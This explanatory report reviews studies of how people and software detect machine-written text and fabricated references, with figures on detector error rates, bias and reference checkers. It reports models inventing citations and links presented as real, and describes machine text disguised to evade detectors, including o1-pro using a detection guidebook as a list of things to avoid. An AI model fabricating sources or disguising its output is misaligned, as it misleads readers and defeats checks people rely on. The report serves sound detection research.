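Other clues mislead readers. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), people reading health advice took emotion as a sign of a human author, but machine-written advice on diabetes also contained emotion. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), personal pronouns are another false sign of a human author.

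Grammar can mislead people about whether a machine wrote a text. Russell's inexperienced readers thought people were more likely than machines to write correct sentences, whereas the panel knew that machine text usually has fewer mistakes. In Milan, some translators took Moravia's unconventional grammar, which was probably deliberate, as evidence that a machine had written the text.

People also tend to think a human wrote the text they find easier to read. Without feedback, Czech participants' odds of answering correctly were almost eight times higher when the passage they found more readable was the human one. With feedback, the ratio fell to 3.4.

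Wikipedia's editors wrote a guide to recognizing machine-written text by its style, called "Signs of AI writing". The guide, as quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), lists patterns that editors observed in thousands of machine-written passages. The University of Calgary (2025) gives "stands as a" and "it's important to" as examples, and adds that many people use these phrases without AI. The guide also says that the patterns it lists occur in human writing, since models learned to write from human text, including Wikipedia. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* reports that the guide advises looking for several signs together.

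People who are good at spotting machine text can't necessarily pass on that skill in a written list of clues. Russell and colleagues compiled their panel's clues into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o as instructions for detecting machine text. GPT-4o caught 76% of the machine-written articles with the guidebook, compared with 71% without it, but also wrongly flagged slightly more of the human-written ones. It caught only one of the 30 disguised articles, which o1-pro had written using the same guidebook as a list of things to avoid.

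### Typical errors

Readers who judge by style can falsely accuse human writers who sound formal or formulaic. Russell's inexperienced readers took any neutral tone as a sign of machine writing. The panel accused far fewer human writers. When its members did make false accusations, they mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the writer had used words like "delve" or "crucial". One member wrongly labeled 9 of the 30 human articles in the second experiment machine-written. Readers can also mistake dull or unfamiliar human writing for machine output. Of Farrell's 68 translators, 27 rated Moravia's story as probably machine-written, some because they thought it lacked depth.

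Readers can also make the opposite error and miss machine text that someone has made informal. The panel member who caught none of the disguised articles treated slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. The same reader had caught only 5 of o1-pro's 30 undisguised articles, because those also contained contractions and colloquial phrases.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether an untrained reader is right. The inexperienced readers in Russell's first experiment rated their confidence at 4.03 on average on a scale of 1 to 5, not far below the panel's 4.39. In the Czech experiment, participants without feedback were least accurate when they were most certain, scoring below 50%. Feedback largely corrected this. A teacher who has never found out which past suspicions were correct is in the same position as the group without feedback.

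Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned half of them that a detector would scan the result. Another 251 people then compared the pieces in pairs and chose the one "written by a human". Neither choice was correct, because both writers had used AI, but the judges did not know this. They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. Tabach found no measurable difference between the two groups' texts, so it is unclear what the judges were responding to.

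### Readers who could not look anything up

These experiments can't show whether judging style works better or worse than checking facts, because they asked participants to judge authorship, not to look up sources. Farrell banned phones and laptops so that nobody could find Moravia's story online. Loth and colleagues checked their machine-written news for factual consistency beforehand, to keep judging style separate from spotting errors. Their design also called for both real and fake news from people and from machines, so finding that a story was false would not have shown whether a person or a machine wrote it.

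Russell's articles would have been better suited to comparing checks with judgments of style. The models were told to include quotations from relevant experts, and the panel mentioned quotations in 22% of its explanations, often because they sounded too formal or too much alike. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, though only one panel member noticed such names. A reader with a search engine could have checked whether the quoted experts existed. But Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy, since their readers seldom seemed to rely on it.

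Searching for names would have worked less well on o1-pro's articles, because they tended to name real people. The reader would have had to check whether those people had said the quoted words.

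## Tests of software that judges text by its style

Like the readers in those experiments, style detectors use only a text's wording, from which they compute a score. Some measure how predictable the text is to a language model, and others are trained on examples of human and machine writing.

### From wording to a score

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a detector can run the same calculation on a finished text. At each word, it records the probability that a model would have given that word after the ones before it. It then combines the results into a measure called perplexity:

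**perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of the word probabilities**

Suppose the four words of a short sentence have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, each word is as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely words. If the writer replaces the second word with a rare one with probability 1/2048, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 16. Machine text tends to score low because a model mostly picks likely words, so the detector flags texts below some cutoff.

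People write predictable sentences too, so many detectors look at more than the average. GPTZero also measures how much the surprise varies through a text, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in 2026. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, built a detector on the same idea after observing that human writing varies more in vocabulary and structure. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and compares the probabilities of the altered versions with that of the original, because a model's own text tends to become less probable when changed. These methods need no training examples, but they work best with access to the model that wrote the text, as Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) note in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, and a teacher rarely knows which model that was.

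The other kind of detector is a classifier, a neural network that reads a text and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Its developers collect human texts, have language models write counterparts, and label each text with its origin. Training on these texts adjusts the network's settings until machine texts score near 1 and human texts near 0. Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. Pangram's developers also repeatedly look for human texts that are hard to classify and train on those, which they say pushes false positives towards zero.

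A classifier learns whatever separates the human texts from the machine texts in its training set, including accidents of how the set was assembled. For example, ChatGPT's answers tend to be longer than human answers to the same prompt. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes how a detector trained on such data learns to treat length as a sign of machine writing and flags long human texts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) still lists as an open question whether detectors learn general features of machine writing or quirks of their training sets.

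### Choosing the threshold

Detectors that score text need a threshold above which a text is labelled machine-written. Raising the threshold reduces the number of human writers wrongly flagged but lets more machine text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured this trade-off at the University of Chicago with 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés. Four language models each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every passage. Three commercial detectors scored the texts, as did RoBERTa, a free classifier trained on text by GPT-2, a model from 2019.

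The table gives the error rates at a loose threshold of 0.1 and a strict one of 0.9. The miss rates are for text by Claude Opus 4, the hardest of the four models for GPTZero and Originality.ai to detect.

| Detector | Human text flagged at 0.1 | Human text flagged at 0.9 | Machine text missed at 0.1 | Machine text missed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
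| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 0.1% | 29.9% | 42.4% |
| RoBERTa | 97.7% | 89.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Changing the cutoff score hardly changed GPTZero's results because it gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. RoBERTa missed little machine-written text only because it flagged almost everything.

Originality.ai looks poor here, but a different threshold changes the picture completely. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre, it missed 0.2% of Claude Opus 4's novel excerpts and flagged 0.25% of the human ones. That threshold was 0.0032. The detector had ranked almost every machine excerpt above almost every human one, but many of the machine excerpts still had low scores. Anyone who read a score of 0.05 as a 5% chance of machine writing would have been badly wrong. (Thresholds chosen on the test texts themselves also flatter every detector, since a real user has to choose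 in advance.)

Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, then set each detector's threshold to stay below that rate. With a limit of 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of the text from most models. However, the test was too small to confirm a false positive rate that low, because a single false positive among 1,992 passages would be 0.05%.

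Larger samples support the claim. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period when machine text should have been absent or very rare. In *IdeaLens* (2026), it flagged none of 10,000 pages from April 2019.

In the earlier example, where a machine wrote 1 essay in 100, only 16% of accusations were correct. With a false positive rate of 0.01% instead of 5%, the same detector would accuse 95 writers correctly and about one wrongly. The base-rate problem therefore doesn't rule out Pangram 4, at least if students' essays resemble web pages closely enough for the rate to carry over, which isn't safe to assume. Pangram 4 also missed 29% of the non-English machine texts in one benchmark, so avoiding false accusations may mean missing more machine-written text in some languages.

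Very short texts are harder to judge. Jabarian and Imas tested passages under 50 words separately. By their published rates, GPTZero missed roughly one in ten of the machine-written passages, and Pangram missed about one in sixty. The highest miss rates, 44% for GPTZero and 22% for Pangram, were for short news items by Claude Opus 4, but they seem to be based on only nine passages.

### Imitated authors and altered papers

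Epoch AI collected 495 human passages of about 500 words from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote some texts from a short plain prompt and others from real passages by one of the authors, whose style they had to imitate. Epoch AI used each detector's classification at its default setting.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain machine text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
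|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 |

The detectors caught almost all the plain text, even though the models were about a year newer than those in the Chicago test. Imitation caused nearly all the misses, and genre made a big difference. Pangram missed one of 99 fiction imitations and a quarter of the scientific ones. It did worst on scientific imitations by Gemini, missing 16 of 33, though the small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

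Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a verdict of "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss because a machine had written the whole passage. Counting it as a catch would lower the miss rates to 6% and 9%. It would add no false positives in this test, since no human passage received that verdict. However, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that Pangram's false positive rate on real applicants' work was much higher when "mixed" counted as a flag.

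Originality.ai made opposite errors in the two tests. In the Chicago test, with a threshold of 0.5, it flagged about 0.1% of human passages and missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's text. Epoch AI found that it flagged 4% of human passages, mostly fiction, and caught almost all plain machine text. A different version or default threshold could explain the difference. Companies update detectors without notice, so an error rate measured last year may not describe the product a school uses today.

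The least favourable results come from a University of Florida study, *Watching the detectors* (2026). Layton, Medeiros, Butler and Traynor took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had language models write a counterpart of each, and ran five popular commercial detectors on both sets. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. Two of the five detectors did well, but reliability fell sharply when the researchers made a trivial change to their instructions to the models. They concluded that such tools are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

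Although their conclusions differ, the Florida and Chicago researchers both found a large gap between good and bad detectors, so a school that buys one without knowing its error rates could get a good one or a bad one. Their findings differ on disguised text. After the Chicago researchers, Jabarian and Imas, ran their machine-written passages through commercial disguising software, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. The Florida team found that even simple changes fooled the detectors.

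Traynor also concludes that nobody has the tools to measure how much academic writing comes from machines. That is plainly right for the bad detectors, but it seems too strong for a detector with a false positive rate of 0.05%. If such a detector flags 10% of papers in a field, false positives account for at most about 0.05 percentage points of that, and any disguised text it misses would make the true share higher. The 10% is therefore a rough minimum, provided that the false positive rate holds in that field.

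*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) points out that tests on undisguised text overstate how much a detector will catch in use, especially from the people a publisher most wants to catch. Honest writers don't disguise their text, so they still face the full rate of false positives.

### Who is wrongly flagged

*Who Wrote This?* recounts the best-known evidence of bias, a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The essays that all seven flagged had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording. People writing in a second language often rely on familiar words and constructions, so detectors that treat predictable text as machine-written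 can wrongly flag their work. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average share flagged fell to 11.6%.

*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same TOEFL essays. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 essays (23.1%), far fewer than the older detectors did, but still a much larger share than it flagged of native speakers' essays. Predictability doesn't seem to be the cause this time, because the detector's scores had almost no correlation with it. In Czech, the same study found no significant gap between native and non-native writers, and the small differences didn't consistently favor either group.

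A detector built for one kind of text can do better. *Who Wrote This?* also describes work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and didn't disadvantage non-native writers. This result applies to that exam, because the detectors were trained on its essays.

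Comparisons of native and non-native writers are weakened because the two groups may also differ in topic, education and purpose. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing each of 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers with a version edited by a native speaker. An editing company that employs one of them supplied the documents. If non-native wording caused the false positives, editing should reduce them.

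Editing reduced the share of documents that some detectors flagged and increased it for others. Among documents from 2018 to 2022, a classifier called MAGE flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions. Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on a model's probabilities, flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions. Polished English is predictable, which may explain the increase. An author who pays for editing to avoid suspicion could therefore be more likely to be flagged, depending on which detector the journal uses.

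Across the 13 free detectors that Park and colleagues tested, the false positive rate on the originals ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. The highest rates reflect the detectors' thresholds more than the writers. Four simple predictability detectors flagged practically everything, so their standard cutoffs were useless for academic prose, and RoBERTa flagged 93%, much as it did in Chicago. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two models, flagged almost none of the same documents. Non-native academic writing therefore doesn't necessarily look like machine text. But the study included no native authors, so it can't show whether any gap between the groups remains.

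The evidence is thinner for other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes only anecdotal reports that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for a machine's. It also repeats a claim by Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, that the detector's false positives differ significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

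Academic field may also matter. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, with much higher rates outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Some of the researchers had probably used AI, so the number of false flags is unknown.

Both detectors often flagged abstracts that a model had only edited. Whether such a flag is a false positive depends on the rule the writer had to follow. If a journal forbids machine-written text but allows language correction, a flag on an abstract whose English was corrected by a chatbot is a false positive, because the writer followed the rule. *Who Wrote This?* gives harder cases, such as a writer who accepts a machine's outline and then writes every sentence. Testers have to define "AI-written" before they can count a detector's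 errors in such cases.

### A mathematical limit on detection

Better engineering can remove some of these errors, but perhaps not all of them. If either a person or a machine could have written an essay, no software can be certain which one did.

The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It equals 1 minus the sum, over all essays, of the smaller of the two probabilities. TV is 0 if people and machines are equally likely to write each essay, and 1 if they never write the same essay. For any detector at any threshold, the false positive rate and the false negative rate add up to at least 1 − TV, so the share of machine text it catches can't exceed its false positive rate plus TV.

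Sadasivan and colleagues averaged that ceiling over all possible false positive rates and obtained a limit on a common measure of quality, the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

**AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2**

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text a detector can catch with 1% false positives |
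|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

A high AUROC can be misleading. As the last row shows, a detector with an AUROC of 0.995 may still have to miss 9% of machine text to keep false accusations at 1%.

The formula is a theorem, but whether it matters in practice depends on TV, which nobody can measure directly for real writing. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models get better at imitating people, and reported some evidence for this from simulations and estimates.

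Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula and reply that a detector often has more than one text to judge. Small differences add up. If all the samples come independently from the same source, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, however small it is for one sample, unless the two sources are identical. The number of samples needed to reach a given AUROC grows in proportion to

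**(1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − AUROC))**

With a TV of 0.1 and a target of 0.99, this comes to about 460 samples, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Halving TV quadruples the number. A longer text helps in a similar way, but its sentences add less than separate samples would because they depend on one another.

*Detecting AI-Generated Text* notes that joining unrelated posts by one author makes detection easier. This works better for a social media account, which may have hundreds of posts, than for a student who hands in one essay. A teacher can't simply add the student's essays from last year, because the student may have written those alone and used a chatbot only for this one.

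If a detector's two error rates add up to 3%, the rule about errors implies that TV is at least 0.97. In recent tests, Pangram's error rates added up to about 3% in Chicago with a threshold of 0.5, and to less on Epoch AI's plain text, so human and machine writing hardly overlapped in those collections. Models' default writing has not converged with human writing as Sadasivan and colleagues expected, even in models released three years after their paper.

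The results on imitation fit their argument better. They wrote that the machine text in the comparison could come from a model trained to mimic particular people, and Epoch AI's models did something similar with a few samples. Pangram caught 75% of the scientific imitations and flagged no human science, so TV is at least 0.75, allowing for sampling error. The missed texts don't prove that detection has reached its limit. A better detector might catch them, so tests like these can show that TV is large but not that it is small.

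The errors on passages under 50 words fit the view of Chakraborty and colleagues that more text makes detection easier. But Epoch AI's passages were all about the same length, and Pangram still missed 25% of the scientific imitations and 1% of the fictional ones, so length is clearly not the only factor. Nobody in these tests tried the detectors on longer imitations, which would settle whether extra text helps catch them.

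### What an accused writer can check

Even a low average error rate does little to help an individual writer who is accused. Plagiarism software shows the source passage, so anyone can compare it with the writer's text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes that style detectors can't cite such evidence, so nobody can cross-check their verdicts. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram's founder has called its system a black box whose verdicts nobody can trace. That makes Pangram, the most accurate detector in these tests, one of the hardest to question. A perplexity score is easier to explain, but it shows only that the writer's words were predictable.

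The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, reports that some authors have changed their style to avoid sounding like AI, and that authors worry about how they would defend themselves if accused of using it. When Pangram flagged a prize-winning story in the magazine *Granta*, the magazine and the prize's organisers stood by the story, arguing that detectors are imperfect. Any flagged writer could make the same argument, including one who had used AI, so it can't show that a particular writer is innocent.

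Writers can offer other evidence, such as earlier drafts, notes or an oral explanation of the argument, but all of it has to come from outside the finished text. A writer who kept no drafts may have little to show.

In Times Higher Education's *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, a researcher describes how a journal editor made this accusation. The researcher had just added a statement that nobody had used generative AI at any stage of the work. The editor replied that a detection program had classified the paper as mainly AI-written, citing its "unusually high fluency" among other things, and asked for a major rewrite. He also called the paper by the title of an unrelated study. The researcher could point out the wrong title and the editor could check it, but neither could test the verdict on fluency. If the editor had objected that a book in the reference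 list did not exist, both could have searched for it.

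## Tests of software that looks up references

A reference checker can run that search for every entry in a list. Its usefulness depends on how many references are false and how often it flags a valid one by mistake.

### How often models invent references

Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply the references missing from 69 biomedical passages. In 55.4% of their 24,518 responses, the models named a paper that none of four databases contained. Ministral 3B, a very small model, did so 98.4% of the time. The rate was 33.6% for DeepSeek-R1, and 78.6% and 89.2% for two downloadable OpenAI models. Among the models that rarely declined to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 13.0%. Claude Opus 4.8, which declined more often, had a rate of 10.2%. The five models released in 2026 averaged 35.3%.

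In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabrication that had appeared in print. The models almost never reproduced that reference and usually invented a different one. A blacklist of known fabrications would therefore catch few new ones.

Naser asked ten models, many of them small, for references in four fields. The table gives the share of references that scored below each of the study's two cutoffs for matching a database record.

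| Model | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The figures in the right-hand column are still a little too high, because a web search found that 8 of 75 sampled references with low scores were real. OpenAI's small model improved greatly between versions, while Anthropic's got worse. At the stricter cutoff, 26.6% of references on language technology and AI failed, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering, which has a smaller literature online.

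Naser found that models add no formal references unless asked, but the software counted a reference in those answers only if it had at least two of three features: an author with a year, a journal or conference name, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. A passing mention of "Smith's 2019 study" would not have counted.

Topaz and colleagues tested models without web search, which many chatbots now have. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined the web addresses that ten systems with search gave as sources. They counted an address as invented if it didn't lead to a page and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The rate was 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.8% for GPT-4o. It was highest, at 13.3%, for Gemini's "deep research" mode, which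 runs many searches and writes a long report. The rate for OpenAI's equivalent was 3.5%.

Search seems to help a lot, but these figures can't show how much. A real page that the archive never saved counts as invented, and a working address may lead to the wrong article. The systems were also older than the best ones in the biomedical test.

Models can remove most of their bad links if they have a tool for testing them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models such a tool, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell from 4.9–16.0% to under 1%. In a separate count, the researchers classified 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented. The smaller GPT-5-nano also used the tool, but it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

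### The chance that a list contains a fabrication

Even a low rate per reference can affect many lists. If each reference has a probability *f* of being fabricated, it has a probability 1 − *f* of being genuine. If the references are independent, the chance that a list of *n* references contains at least one fabrication is

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

For 20 references and a rate of 5%, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

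| Share of references fabricated | List of 5 | List of 20 | List of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39% | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Asking for a longer list doesn't appear to change *f*, since *GhostCite* (2026) reports no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references. But fabrications are not independent in practice, because some writers check their references and others paste in whatever a chatbot supplies. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) found 13 fabricated references in 50 survey papers about language models, 11 of them in two papers. When fabrications cluster like this, fewer lists contain a fabrication than the formula predicts, but the affected lists contain more of them.

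The same formula applies to false alarms. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of correct references will flag at least one entry in 18% of error-free lists of 20. A journal that rejected every flagged paper would wrongly reject the papers containing those lists.

### One reference on its way through a checker

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found a reference to a real 2023 paper called "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be". The reference gives the correct conference and DOI, but it lists as authors David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, prominent researchers in the field who did not write the paper. Suppose a checker receives a PDF containing this reference.

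The software first has to find the reference list and divide it into entries. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a free checker that locates the list by rules of thumb and rejoins entries split by a page break. If the list is divided wrongly, two references can merge into one, or half of a reference can become a separate entry. Software can also miss the list altogether. In an earlier version of İlter's audit, the software extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

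The checker then parses each entry, which means labeling its parts, such as authors, title and year. The dash in the example's title might lead a parser to cut the title short. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, found that a parser with fixed rules extracted the authors correctly from 85.6% of references. A language model that reread the same text raised this to 98.2%. Parsing can also break identifiers. İlter's earlier software captured text that followed the DOIs, which made valid DOIs unusable.

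Once the parts are labelled, the checker searches for them in one or more databases. HalluCiteChecker uses copies of three databases, which cover computing well and should include the example. They would not include most books on the history of canals, so a sound reference to one would look false. Online databases cover more subjects, but they may reject requests from a program that sends too many. If the checker treats a rejected request as proof that the work doesn't exist, it will flag a sound reference.

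Next comes the comparison with the database record. HalluCiteChecker compares only titles, because writers abbreviate authors' names and journals in many ways. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, divides by the length of the longer title, and subtracts the result from 1. A score of at least 0.9 is a match. The example passes easily, false authors and all. A sound reference that left out the paper's long subtitle would fail, since the main title has 47 characters and the full title has 111, which gives a score of about 0.42. (Denny and colleagues avoid this by also comparing main titles and subtitles separately.)

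Software that compares authors would catch the example only if it gives them enough weight. Naser's score gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, so a reference with the right title and year but invented authors scores 80, just enough to count as confirmed. Stricter rules can flag genuine references that use initials, "et al." or a nickname. İlter's software compares authors, but it flagged only two of nine fabricated references that reused details from real papers.

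If the databases have no match, some checkers search elsewhere. RefChecker, which Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) describe in *Phantom References*, passes unresolved references to a web search. This can find a real report or book that the databases lack. It can also return pages that cite a nonexistent work, which the checker may wrongly count as evidence that the work exists. A search for "The art of writing a scientific article", the sample reference from Elsevier's guidelines, could return hundreds of papers that cite it. A checker that stops at the first matching title never runs a web search for this example.

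Finally, the checker gives a verdict. In the example, "real" and "nonexistent" would both be inaccurate, because the paper exists but the reference lists the wrong authors. Russinovich and colleagues count a reference like this as hallucinated but ignore differences in year or venue. Li and colleagues' checker, CiteTracer, identifies the faulty field. It also has a separate class for doubtful cases, such as "Kate" for "Katherine", which a checker with only two verdicts would have to force into one of them.

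### Five checkers on the same references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and classified 33 as problematic and 71 as sound.

| Checker | Problematic references caught | Problematic references missed | Sound references flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
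|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker flagged 97% of faulty references but also 51% of sound ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so a flag only roughly doubles the odds that a reference is faulty. HalluCiteChecker flagged far fewer references of both kinds but has nearly the same ratio. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags were useless in this test. It is designed for papers in one conference's format, so other formats may have caused errors.

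RefChecker was much more reliable when it passed a reference than when it flagged one. Only one of the 36 references it did not flag was problematic, so an editor could have set those aside and checked the other 68 by hand.

The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. Allowing only for chance, RefChecker's true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 62%. "Problematic" covers wrong DOIs, mismatched venues and outdated publication details as well as fabrication. Some of HalluCiteChecker's misses may be real titles with wrong details, which it was not built to catch. RefChecker reports minor discrepancies as well as suspected fabrications, which may account for some of its 36 false alarms.

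Hallucinator's results depended heavily on the test. Badalova and Mayr found that it flagged 39% of sound references. In a test by Li and colleagues, it flagged 17% of sound references when it read them from PDFs, but only 3% when it received them in BibTeX, a format that labels each part. It also caught only 24% of the faulty BibTeX references, probably because many had a wrong year, venue or identifier, and its verdict depends on titles and authors.

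### Chatbots as reference checkers

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested whether chatbots can tell if a reference is real, using 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real references, for example by changing a word in the title or adding an author. The other 467 came from manuscripts and included real works with wrong details. Each group of fakes had its own set of real citations for comparison.

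The table also includes GPTZero's citation checker and Shi and colleagues' own system, which is called CiteAudit too.

| Checker | Altered fakes caught (of 2,500) | Real citations flagged (of 3,586) | Manuscript fakes caught (of 467) | Real citations flagged (of 2,889) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
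| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real citations in one set and nearly half of those in the other, 1,379 of 2,889. Someone who tested it only on the first set would have thought its accusations completely reliable. Shi and colleagues found that chatbots don't dependably search even when told to, and a chatbot that relies on memory can easily flag an obscure but real paper. That doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on the first set, where GPT-5.2 made no false accusations. Shi and colleagues say that models behaved consistently across the two sets, which is hard to reconcile with either result.

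The CiteAudit system divides the work among several models. One extracts the reference, others look for it in a store of verified references, on the web and in scholarly sources, and another compares what they find. The team that reported the system's results also built the test, and the results differ between versions of its paper. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, citing the first version, reported that the system caught all 467 fake citations from manuscripts and wrongly flagged 100 real ones. In the revised version, it catches 444 fakes and wrongly flags 149 real citations.

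Newer chatbots did better in Li and colleagues' test, which used PDFs of computer science references. GPT-5.5 caught 90% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 50 of the 1,015 sound ones, or 5%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 2% of the sound ones but caught only 80% of the faulty ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 58%. But GPT-5.5 also labelled 152 of 245 doubtful references as hallucinated. These cited real papers, but used a nickname for an author or gave a detail, such as a page number, that no available source could confirm or contradict.

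CiteTracer caught 99.8% of the faulty references in the same test and flagged 7% of the sound ones. Li and colleagues also ran it on 957 citations that conference organisers had rejected as fabricated. It flagged 929 and marked the other 28 as doubtful. That collection contained no sound references, so the second test couldn't measure false alarms.

### What happens when fabrications are rare

About a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's small test were problematic. The share is far smaller in ordinary papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 39 in 10,000 references on arXiv were fabricated. If RefChecker's rates from the small test applied to arXiv, it would catch about 38 of those 39 fabrications (39 × 32/33), but it would also flag about 5,050 of the 9,961 sound references (9,961 × 36/71). Fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would be correct.

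Here is the same calculation for other checkers:

| Checker and test | Fabrications flagged | Sound references flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker, Badalova and Mayr | 38 | 5,050 | 0.7% |
| HalluCiteChecker, Badalova and Mayr | 21 | 2,810 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2, Shi and colleagues' manuscripts | 31 | 4,750 | 0.6% |
| CiteAudit, Shi and colleagues' manuscripts | 37 | 510 | 7% |
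| GPT-5.5, Li and colleagues' PDFs | 35 | 490 | 7% |
| CiteTracer, Li and colleagues' PDFs | 39 | 680 | 5% |
| CiteTracer, Li and colleagues' BibTeX files | 39 | 330 | 11% |

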